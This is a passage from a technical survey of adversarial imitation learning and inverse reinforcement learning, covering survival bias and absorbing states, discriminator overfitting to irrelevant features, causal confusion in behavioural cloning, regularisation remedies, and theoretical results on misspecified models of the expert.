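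Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the three-state example into a pair of diagnostic tasks with a limit of ten steps. Every step gives a reward of 1 in the first task, so the best policy loops until time runs out, and −1 in the second, so the best policy finishes at once. They ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks. Two matched the expert when looping was right and did worse than random when finishing was right, and the third did the reverse. Each had 500,000 steps of expert data and 500,000 steps of practice in a world with three states, so a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failures. Two papers that report results for "GAIL" may therefore have tested programs with opposite biases.

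### A reward for being finished

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the discriminator assign a reward to the end of an episode too. When an episode terminates, in either the expert's recordings or the learner's runs, their program adds a step into an *absorbing state*, which represents the end of the episode and leads only to itself. An extra number in the state is 1 here and 0 everywhere else, and all the other numbers are set to zero. The discriminator then rewards the absorbing state as it does any other state, and the learner counts that reward as continuing forever.

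In the three-state example, each run now has one more recorded move, from the absorbing state to itself. Each of the expert's moves now makes up a third of its data. The learner's first move makes up two fifths of its data, and each of its other moves makes up a fifth. With the same formula, −ln(1 − D), the first move earns 0.606, while reaching the goal and staying in the absorbing state each earn 0.981. The direct path is now worth 97.7 and the loop 96.4, so a learner maximizing this reward finishes early, because each step in the absorbing state earns more reward than repeating the first move. On Hopper, the absorbing state gets a low reward instead, because an expert that stays up until the time limit never enters it, and the discriminator learns to associate it with the learner's falls.

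The program has to know whether an episode terminated or ran out of time, because only termination should lead to the absorbing state. Older versions of the Gym library sent the same signal for both. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that the fix therefore needs extra information from the environment, such as its time limit.

Researchers also disagree about how to compute the value of the state after an episode ends. With discount factor γ, a reward r that repeats forever has a total value of r/(1 − γ), so a program can use this value directly. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable in practice than letting the learner estimate the value step by step. *RAPID* (2025), which applies IRL to fast drone flight, reports that the step-by-step estimate often causes instability when runs frequently end at a goal or in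 a collision.

Methods without a discriminator can have the same fault. IQ-Learn infers a reward from learned action values and assumes that the value of an absorbing state is zero. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that this assumption kept the learner from reaching the goal consistently, and replaced the zero with the directly computed value.

### When there are several ways to finish

The absorbing state is the same whether an episode ended in success or failure. Jena and colleagues suspected that this would matter when a task can end in more than one way, and tested it in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the learner must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends the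 episode. Each learner had 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| ln D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned end-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

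Survival bias was worst in the first row, where the learners mostly wandered until time ran out. The third row is the counterpart of the Hopper test. With a constant penalty and no demonstrations, the learner solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, it went to the nearest door.

With a learned end-state reward, the learner opened the right door only 26 per cent of the time, about as often as by chance. The three-state example suggests why. The absorbing state in that example supplied about 96 of the direct path's 97.7 points. If opening the wrong door leads to the same stream of reward, one bad step at the end reduces the total reward comparatively little. Giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state might help, although someone would have to specify which endings differ. The comparison is slightly unfair to Kostrikov and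 colleagues' method, because Jena and colleagues tested their own version of it with a different policy optimiser.

The last row shows the alternative Jena and colleagues recommend, a *neutral* reward, which can be positive or negative. They use AIRL's reward formula without the rest of AIRL. A step the expert would never take now gets a negative reward, so the agent no longer gains by looping. In the three-state example, with a perfect discriminator, the step back would have a reward of minus infinity.

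Their argument assumes a discriminator that already rewards each expert action and penalises every other action equally. This is not true at the start of training, when nearly everything the learner does looks wrong to the discriminator. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tried the same formula on standard control tasks with five demonstrations and no absorbing state. The table shows returns from GAIL trained with the PPO optimiser, scaled so that the expert scores about 1.

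| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | Half-cheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| ln D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The neutral reward failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where episodes end early if the robot falls or loses its posture. It scored almost the same as ln D there, which suggests that the robot learned to end the episode quickly under both rewards. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode runs to full length, the choice of formula made almost no difference. Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought. Another explanation is that most of these benchmarks reward survival, so the bias helps the learner and goes unnoticed.

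However, a positive reward does not guarantee good performance. Wang also tested e^D, which is always at least 1, and it scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant. The optimiser matters too. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward worked very well when Wang replaced PPO with TD3.

Other methods keep the reward positive and try to weaken the bias. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues multiply the discriminator's reward by a score for how closely a pair resembles the demonstrations, so unfamiliar steps receive almost no reward. They report less bias on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The method would not fix the three-state example, though, because the first move resembles the demonstrations and the learner can repeat it. With their preferred reward, D times the score, the loop would yield about 1.64 and the direct path 1.16. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning*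 (2025) still uses a positive reward, deliberately keeping it between 0 and 1.

None of these methods shows how the expert would value an ending that never occurs in the demonstrations. This matters when someone reuses a learned reward in an environment where episodes can end in new ways. There, the undetermined constant in AIRL's reward may control whether the new agent tries to end the episode or prolong it. The simulated ships that loitered in high-reward waters instead of sailing to port may be an example, if their episodes ended on arrival.

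### What a benchmark score can hide

The rule that ends an episode also contains information about the task, because whoever wrote it had to decide what counts as success or failure. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, gives two examples. In CartPole an episode ends when a balanced pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A learner can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. An absorbing state lets different algorithms exploit this information equally well, but doesn't remove it.

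Behavioural cloning doesn't benefit from this bias, because it doesn't interact with the environment during training. When GAIL beats cloning on Hopper, part of its lead may come from the rule that a fall ends the episode. Orsini and colleagues likewise concluded that, without absorbing states, the bias drives much of the learning on similar tasks.

The library therefore does not allow training GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length by default. Its GAIL code still uses imitation's version of −ln(1 − D), which avoids survival bias when all episodes are equally long. A companion project provides fixed-length versions of many MuJoCo tasks. The documentation allows exceptions where the ending reveals little about the task, such as when a robot hand must solve a Rubik's cube without the robot falling over, provided researchers disclose the extra information.

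Researchers who want to keep the original tasks could also train a policy with D fixed at 0.5, so that it learns nothing from the demonstrations, and report its score next to that of the policy trained with a learned D. They usually scale scores so that a random policy gets zero and the expert gets 100 per cent. On Hopper, the random policy in Orsini and colleagues' study scored 18 and the expert scored 2,798, so a policy that scored 1,000 without demonstrations would get 35 per cent on that scale.

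## What the discriminator learns from a small set of demonstrations

The ambiguities described so far would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. When there are only a few, the discriminator can also distinguish the expert from the learner by details unrelated to the task, and the learned reward then depends on those details.

Ho and Ermon's smallest half-cheetah dataset held about 200 state-action pairs. Each pair is a list of 23 numbers, 17 for the state and 6 for the action. On the humanoid task, each pair has nearly 400 numbers. The numbers vary continuously, so the learner practically never repeats a recorded pair exactly. A flexible enough discriminator could output almost 1 on the recorded pairs and almost 0 everywhere else, which would leave the learner with almost no reward. Ho and Ermon's penalty on the cost function does little to prevent this, because it averages over only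 the recorded expert pairs.

GAIL can still learn from so few pairs because its discriminator is a neural network, which tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The reward is high around the demonstrated pairs, and the network's design and training determine how far that region extends. Ho and Ermon's network had about 12,600 adjustable weights on this task, enough to memorise 200 pairs. The expert's pairs were also easier to memorise than the learner's, because each round of training reused the same expert pairs but brought new learner pairs.

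The 200 pairs are also not 200 independent observations. Consecutive steps are much alike, and anything that stays fixed during a run, such as the lighting, is sampled only four times in four demonstrations. Suppose the state includes 20 irrelevant on-off features, and a coin toss sets each one at the start of every run. A given feature has a 1 in 8 chance of taking the same value in all four demonstrations, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 93 per cent. With ten demonstrations, it falls to 4 per cent.

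### A lamp that happened to be on

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block. By chance, a nearby lamp was on in all four demonstrations, but it is on in only half of the learner's runs. The expert holds the block up in 80 per cent of the recorded frames. The learner does so in 10 per cent of frames early in training and eventually reaches 80 per cent. The table gives the output of the best possible discriminator and the GAIL reward, −ln(1 − D), at both stages.

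| Frame | D, early | Reward, early | D, later | Reward, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block up, lamp on | 0.94 | 2.83 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Block down, lamp on | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Block up, lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block down, lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the arm can't reach the switch, lifting the block won't increase its reward in half of its runs. It may still learn from the other half, as long as its policy ignores the lamp. With three such features instead of one, only an eighth of the runs would be useful.

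If the arm can reach the lamp switch, the reward favors the wrong behavior. Leaving the block on the table with the lamp on earns 0.37, while lifting it with the lamp off earns nothing. Once the learner lifts the block as often as the expert, the reward depends only on the lamp. A new robot trained on this frozen reward would learn to switch on the lamp but would have no reason to lift the block.

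### Memorised block positions

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that 100 demonstrations were not enough to prevent this problem. People recorded the demonstrations by operating a simulated robot arm, and the discriminator received camera images. The score was the number of steps, out of 200, for which the task was solved. With an improved version of GAIL, the learner scored about 165 at lifting a red block. With two more blocks on the table, which the robot could ignore, the learner scored about 30.

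The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues checked this with 25 new demonstrations. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but stayed below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified the human expert's new demonstrations as the learner's. In another test, the researchers started the learner's practice runs from block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the learner from the expert. The learner then did much better.

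The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can use both relevant and irrelevant features to tell the learner from the expert. As the learner gets better at the task, only the irrelevant features still distinguish the two. The improved version of GAIL therefore ended practice runs early when the discriminator's output stayed high for ten steps, which kept successful behaviour rare in the learner's data.

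Żołna and colleagues' main remedy uses the first ten frames of each run. The robot has done almost nothing by then, so any difference between the expert's frames and the learner's is probably irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, an extra term in its training pushes it towards misclassifying them. With this change, the learner scored about 180 despite the extra blocks. However, the method assumes that irrelevant differences already appear in the early frames, so it would not correct for a shadow that falls across the table halfway through the run.

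An irrelevant difference between the learner and the expert can also remove almost all of the reward. *SeMAIL* (2023) describes a simulated cheetah whose video background never matched the expert's. With an earlier method that did not separate the animal from the background, the learner received almost no positive signal from the discriminator.

When every demonstration starts from the same place, the learned reward can even favour the wrong action. In one of Freire and colleagues' diagnostic tasks, the expert starts at the top of a small tree of choices and goes right twice to reach the best end point. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. Methods that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random choice, because the demonstrations only showed going right. Methods with a state-only reward performed closer to random,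 and more demonstrations from the same starting point could not have helped either kind of method.

### Behavioural cloning makes a different mistake

Behavioural cloning is less likely to learn anything from the lamp, because a lamp that was on in every demonstration can't help predict which action the expert took. Żołna and colleagues' cloned policies did about as well with the two extra blocks as without them. However, cloning has trouble with features that vary with the expert's actions but don't cause them.

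de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a brake light on its dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a cloned policy can predict braking from the light and never learn to look for pedestrians. On the road, it brakes only if the light is already on. The researchers reproduced this effect by adding the expert's previous action to the state in several standard tasks. The cloned policies still predicted the expert's actions well on new demonstrations, but they earned lower returns or needed many more demonstrations. In a study of simulated driving that they cite, a cloned policy that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert better, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

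GAIL did not have this problem on Hopper, where its learning curves with and without the extra information did not differ significantly. A likely reason is that a GAIL learner practises with its own previous actions. If it just repeats them, it soon reaches states the expert never visited, which the discriminator can detect. But GAIL needed about 1,500 practice episodes. De Haan and colleagues' method, which tries out policies that ignore different parts of the state, needed only tens, although it used each episode's true return to choose among the policies. On the Atari games they tried, GAIL did no better than chance.

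The same confusion affects real robots. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a cloned policy had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or use a different motion if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations of the horizontal pull had a white background. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Its success rate rose to 84 per cent after the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

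Random inputs seem to cause more trouble for discriminators than for cloning. Freire and colleagues built a five-by-five grid where the learner must reach the centre, and appended 20 random numbers to the learner's two coordinates. Cloning was nearly optimal, while one of three GAIL implementations did much worse than the other two. In another task, the right action depended on which half of a list of 50 numbers had the larger sum. Cloning matched the expert, and most other methods did not. Demonstrations were plentiful, as in their three-state tasks.

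### Limiting what the discriminator can learn

*Regularisation* restricts a model so that it can't fit every detail of its training data. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of regularisation on a simulated humanoid. The learner had one motion-capture clip of each skill, which contained about 100 recorded states.

Peng and colleagues' own method makes the discriminator convert each state into a random code and classify the code instead of the state. A penalty, which the program adjusts during training, limits how much information the code carries about the state. Telling the learner's states from the expert's without error takes one bit of information if both are equally common. With the limit that Peng and colleagues chose, the discriminator has to misclassify at least about 5 per cent of the codes. The table gives the average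 error in the joints' rotation, in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with noise added to the states | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Information limit | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
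| Information limit and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Every version of GAIL learned to run, but regularisation helped greatly with the harder skills. Behavioural cloning failed even with 10,000 state-action pairs from policies trained on the hand-written reward. Adding a fixed amount of noise was less reliable than limiting the information the discriminator could use, because fixed noise can be too small to make the learner's states overlap with the expert's.

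Regularisation can also improve a reward meant for reuse. Peng and colleagues trained AIRL in a maze with two internal walls, then trained a new policy on the learned reward in a mirror image of the maze. The expert's return was 153.2. The new policy's return was −0.2 with plain AIRL, −0.1 with a gradient penalty, 74.0 with the information limit and 156.5 with both. But a version with random codes and no limit on their information reached 62.3, and results varied by more than 30 between runs. The limit itself may therefore have contributed little in this maze without the gradient penalty.

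Each common remedy relies on an assumption about which differences matter.

| Remedy | What it does to the discriminator | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Penalises steep changes in the output | Similar pairs should earn similar rewards |
| Spectral normalisation | Rescales each layer so that it cannot magnify differences between inputs | Similar pairs should earn similar rewards, even far from the data |
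| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Several clues identify the expert, so none is essential |
| Smaller network | Leaves fewer weights for memorising | Relevant differences are simpler than irrelevant ones |
| Slower updates | Trains it less often, or pauses it when it becomes too accurate | It learns the relevant differences first |
| Data augmentation | Randomly changes the brightness, cropping or angle of images | The designer knows which changes are irrelevant |

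Orsini and colleagues ranked several of these remedies by the returns they produced, but a high return does not show that the discriminator ignores irrelevant features. Apart from augmentation, the remedies in the table limit how much the discriminator can learn without specifying what it should ignore. None of them would reliably make it ignore a difference as simple and obvious as the lamp. What counts as "similar" also depends on units, so a gradient penalty treats a position differently if the program records it in centimetres instead of metres.

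Żołna and colleagues found that spectral normalisation helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. They argue that general restrictions can't solve this problem, because the discriminator has to locate the red block, and a network that can do that can also locate the others. A very small discriminator that received the output of a fixed random network instead of the image worked better. Combined with shortened practice runs, it beat cloning but did less well than training on the early frames. Augmentation alone was not enough either, but the early-frames method depended on it, scoring about 10 with the extra blocks without augmentation instead of 180.

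Restricting the discriminator too much can also make it miss important differences between the expert and the learner. In the Klask experiment, *KlaskTron-IL* paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the learner's data exceeded 75 per cent. The expert's speed commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the trained learner used the maximum of 1 metre per second on 99.65 per cent of steps. Unless the program rescaled the actions, speed alone could have separated the two almost perfectly. Yet the discriminator was right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time.

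### Learning from a single run

Several recent methods build the discriminator from a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. *DiffAIL* (2023) adds noise to a state-action pair and trains the network to predict that noise. The prediction error is small for pairs that resemble the demonstrations, and D is based on e^(−error). An error of 0.1 gives D = 0.90 and a reward of 2.35, while an error of 2 gives D = 0.14 and a reward of 0.15. DiffAIL keeps training the discriminator against the learner, although *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes it as fixed once it has learned from the expert's data.

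A related method, DRAIL, computes the error once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner", then converts the difference into D. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which uses DRAIL for legged robots, reports that DRAIL overfits the demonstrations less than an ordinary discriminator does.

*SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the diffusion model to generate artificial expert pairs. It keeps those whose D is above the average for the real expert pairs, and trains the discriminator on seven artificial pairs for every real one. With one demonstration of 1,000 steps, its best half-cheetah return was 5,885, compared with 4,663 for the expert. The learner must therefore have departed from the expert's behaviour in a way that happened to increase the true reward.

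Li and colleagues also compared the total learned reward of each run with its true return. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.93 on four MuJoCo tasks, and between 0.77 and 0.92 for DiffAIL. This comparison uses totals, so the learned reward could still be wrong at individual steps. The artificial pairs contain no new evidence about what the expert wanted. If the lamp was on in every real demonstration, it will most likely be on in the artificial ones.

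Additional demonstrations may make little difference on the standard tasks. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports an average normalised score of 99.1 on four MuJoCo tasks with one trajectory, 98.7 with five, 99.1 with ten and 99.7 with the full dataset of a million steps. One long run of a walking robot already contains many similar strides. Nearly every number in the robot's state describes its own body, which the learner can control, so a discriminator has few irrelevant features to use. Good scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well the same methods would work with a camera image of a cluttered table.

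### Inspecting a learned reward

Żołna and colleagues tested their discriminator on demonstrations kept out of training, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. With only four demonstrations, though, holding one back removes a quarter of the training data. The test also wouldn't show whether the discriminator relies on the lamp, because the lamp was on in the fourth demonstration too.

Researchers can also examine which inputs affect the learned reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, computed how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly, then tested their guesses on hand-edited images. Their networks learned unexpected rules even though the researchers trained them directly on the true reward of each step in an expert's runs, which is much easier than inferring a reward from behaviour.

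In one grid world, the true reward is 1 when the agent reaches a goal block and covers it, but the reward network learned to output 1 when no goal block was visible. The two rules agree as long as there is exactly one goal. When Michaud and colleagues removed the goal from the image, the output was still close to 1, and when they added a second goal, it was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

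Surprisingly, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a world with two goals. Reaching a goal earned about 0 instead of 1, but everything else earned slightly less than 0, so reaching a goal was still best. But if the world contained an object that destroyed all the goals, an agent following this reward would go straight to it.

In the game Seaquest, the network had learned to rely on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns points. In Breakout, where the display changes one step late, the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. Inspection can therefore reveal that a reward relies on the wrong feature without showing how much harm this will do. When the expert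 is a person, the EPIC distance can't be used to find out, because computing it requires the true reward.

Another option is to learn the reward in a form people can read, such as a decision tree. But *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance and favours explaining an ordinary learned reward after training.

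## What goes wrong when the expert is not what the method assumes

An IRL method works backwards from what the expert did to find the reward, so it needs a fixed rule for how a reward leads to behaviour. Researchers call this rule the *behavioural model*. Human experts often don't behave as the model assumes. They plan imperfectly, neglect the future and act on false beliefs, and their demonstrations differ measurably from those of trained programs. If the model is wrong, a learned reward can fit every demonstration and still differ from what the expert wanted.

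### Three models of the expert

Most IRL methods use one of three models of the expert, all described in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). Under *optimality*, the expert only takes actions with the highest long-run value. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the expert takes an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the long-run value of the action if the expert makes no mistakes afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Under *maximum causal entropy*, the expert maximizes long-run reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for choosing randomly now and later.

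Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are easy to confuse, but they can predict very different behaviour. Suppose an expert can take a reward of 1 and stop, or enter a room with ten doors, each worth 0.9. Let β and λ both be 1, with no discounting. A Boltzmann expert compares 1 with 0.9 and stops 52 per cent of the time. A maximum causal entropy expert adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the value of the room for the freedom to choose among ten doors, so it enters 90 per cent of the time. If a method assumes maximum causal entropy but is fitted to the Boltzmann expert's choices, it would account for the low rate of entry by inferring that each door is worth −1.4 instead of 0.9.

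GAIL and AIRL are both based on the maximum causal entropy model. In practice the model hardly affects GAIL, which usually runs with the entropy weight λ set to zero, but AIRL depends on it to extract a reward from the expert's action probabilities.

### An expert who neglects the future

Suppose an expert can take a snack worth 1 now or set off towards a prize worth 20 that is ten steps away. The expert discounts with γ = 0.7, so the prize is worth 0.7¹⁰ × 20 = 0.56 now. The method correctly assumes that the snack is worth 1 and that β is 1, but it wrongly assumes that γ is 0.99.

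| | Expert, γ = 0.7 | Method's account, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the prize | 20 | 0.62 |
| Value today, ten steps away | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Chooses the prize, ten steps away | 39% | 39% |
| Value today, two steps away | 9.8 | 0.61 |
| Chooses the prize, two steps away | over 99.9% | 40% |

The expert takes the snack out of impatience, but the method wrongly infers that the expert would prefer the snack to the prize even if both were available at once. If we move the prize to two steps away, the expert nearly always goes for it, while a learner using the inferred reward still usually takes the snack.

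With the prize ten steps away, however, the learner behaves exactly like the expert. The wrong discount factor and the wrong reward cancel out, so the error does no harm if the aim is only to copy the expert in the same setting. GAIL would copy the same choices, including the expert's mistakes, without modelling the expert's motives. Skalse and Abate likewise note that a reward used for imitation need not reflect the demonstrator's intentions, but a reward used to find out what a person wants must reflect them as faithfully as possible.

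### Which wrong models do little damage

Let f be the model of the expert that the method assumes, and g the rule that the expert really follows. If the true reward is R*, the method observes the policy g(R*) and returns some reward R for which f(R) is the same policy. Roughly, Skalse and Abate call f *robust to misspecification* with g if R is close enough to R* for every possible R*. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the method would find a close enough reward if f were correct.

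In their 2023 paper, "close enough" means either that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, correct dynamics and discount factor, and perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. The table shows for which experts each model still yields a close enough reward.

| Assumed model | Finds the right optimal policies if the expert | Ranks all policies correctly if the expert |
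|---|---|---|
| Optimality | is optimal and uses every optimal action | (no guarantee, even for an optimal expert) |
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | acts as the model predicts for some reward with the right optimal policies | follows the model, with any λ |

The optimality model tolerates no deviation. The guarantee missing from its row holds only in an environment with one state and two actions. The Boltzmann model tolerates the most deviation if we only need the optimal policies, because the expert's errors can follow any pattern as long as the best action remains the most common. The expert with ten doors breaks this condition if it follows maximum causal entropy, since it enters the room 90 per cent of the time although stopping gives more reward.

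Under the strict standard, the learned reward must rank policies the same way the expert's true reward does. Methods that assume Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy can be wrong only about how random the expert is and still meet this standard. A wrong value of β or λ, the parameters that set this randomness, multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the ranking.

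### Slightly wrong discount factors and dynamics

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the ranking of policies can be more than slightly wrong even when the discount factor is only slightly wrong. They had presumed otherwise in 2023. They measured the error with the STARC distance, on which unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart and rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are 1 apart.

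Their theorem covers any model that predicts the same policy for a reward and all its shaped versions, as the three standard models do. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the expert's, the model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only condition on the environment is that in some state the choice of action affects what happens next.

Suppose an expert can walk from home to work either directly, for a reward of 1, or by way of a bank. If the expert is a borrower, they receive 980 on entering the bank and pay 1,000 on leaving it one step later. If the expert is a saver, they pay 980 on entering and receive 1,000 on leaving. Both have a discount factor of γ = 0.98, so the two sums cancel and the detour is worth nothing to either of them. With λ = 1, both walk directly to work 73 per cent of the time.

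A method that assumes γ = 0.99 must infer the same reward for both. But at that discount factor the detour is worth −10 to the borrower and +10 to the saver. The borrower should avoid the bank and the saver should visit it, so the inferred reward is wrong for at least one of them. Larger sums would cause the same problem even if the error in the discount factor were smaller. AIRL's restriction to rewards that depend only on the state doesn't prevent it either. Rewards of 20 for reaching the bank and 1,000 for reaching work leave the expert indifferent between the routes at γ = 0.98, and so do rewards of −20 and −1,000. At γ = 0.99, the detour is better with the positive rewards and the direct route is better with the negative ones.

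Wrong dynamics lead to the same result. The theorem applies to any model in which only an action's average reward over its possible outcomes matters, again including the standard three. If the assumed dynamics differ from the real ones for even one action in one state, the model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where a step right moves the expert straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One expert might earn 1 for every move that ends further right. Another might lose 1 for moving straight right and earn 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both earn 1 on average by stepping right, so they behave identically. If the grid were not slippery, the first would want to go right and the second left.

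An adversarial method assumes the dynamics of the simulator where the learner practises. That assumption is wrong if the demonstrations come from a real robot that moves a little differently, or if the expert had false beliefs about the environment. A method can also misjudge which options the expert was choosing from. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this mistake is catastrophic in some cases.

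Even if the model is correct, a small error in the estimated policy can reverse the learned reward. Suppose an expert with β = 1 gains 0.01 more by going left than right. It goes left 50.25 per cent of the time, and we would need about 160,000 observed choices for that rate to be two standard errors from an even split. With fewer observations, the learned reward may easily favour right instead. Skalse and Abate proved that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 between the learned and true rewards if the observed policy is even slightly off.

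An expert this close to indifference loses very little if the method gets the direction wrong, but the STARC distance ignores how small that loss is. Excluding small rewards does not restore the guarantee, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping and contain only a weak preference.

These theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of rewards can break a guarantee that holds for nearly all the others, and few real experts have huge gains and losses that almost cancel. Limiting the rewards the method may consider could exclude such pairs. For instance, if only one transition earns any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the designer must then be sure that the allowed rewards include the true one. The example of the snack and the prize needs no extreme rewards, only an expert who is much less patient than the method assumes,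 and estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone can't separate an expert's biases from its reward, even when a method tries to infer both. They describe an expert by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the expert's skill and biases. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with the expert's behaviour if together they produce the observed policy.

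Suppose the impatient expert makes no random errors and so always takes the snack. All of these pairs are compatible with its behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Seeks high return, but discounts steeply | Prize 20, snack 1 |
| Always takes the snack, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the expert does, otherwise 0 |
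| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the expert does, otherwise 0 |
| Seeks low return, and discounts steeply | Prize −20, snack −1 |

Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy while ignoring the reward. Observing the expert in more environments doesn't help, since the planner can ignore the reward in all of them. A machine that tried to serve this expert could make terrible choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

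When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. A few lines of code added to the program for the shortest compatible pair can apply its planner to its reward, which gives the expert's policy, and a few more can turn that policy into any of the three middle rows of the table. Those three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the shortest one. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so the first and last rows are about equally simple, although they attribute opposite preferences to the expert.

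The proof requires a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would already have to know that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the three middle rows. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the arguments.

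But simplicity may still help somewhat. If the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to compute it from their real wants and biases, then even the short program for the second row would do that, and then output a reward of zero. A search for short programs might therefore find the right parts without showing which part is the reward, or whether its sign is right.

Further observation could not resolve this ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem with two theories of physics that make identical predictions. Data never change the theories' relative probability, but an engineer can use either one. With an expert's wants, the choice matters, because a machine that acts on the last row of the table would keep the expert away from the prize that the expert values at 20.

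### Adding assumptions about people

People often agree about what someone wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and they propose giving machines similar ones, which they call *normative assumptions*. For example, a machine might assume that a choice people later regret was probably a mistake. With enough of these assumptions, it could use data to infer what people want.

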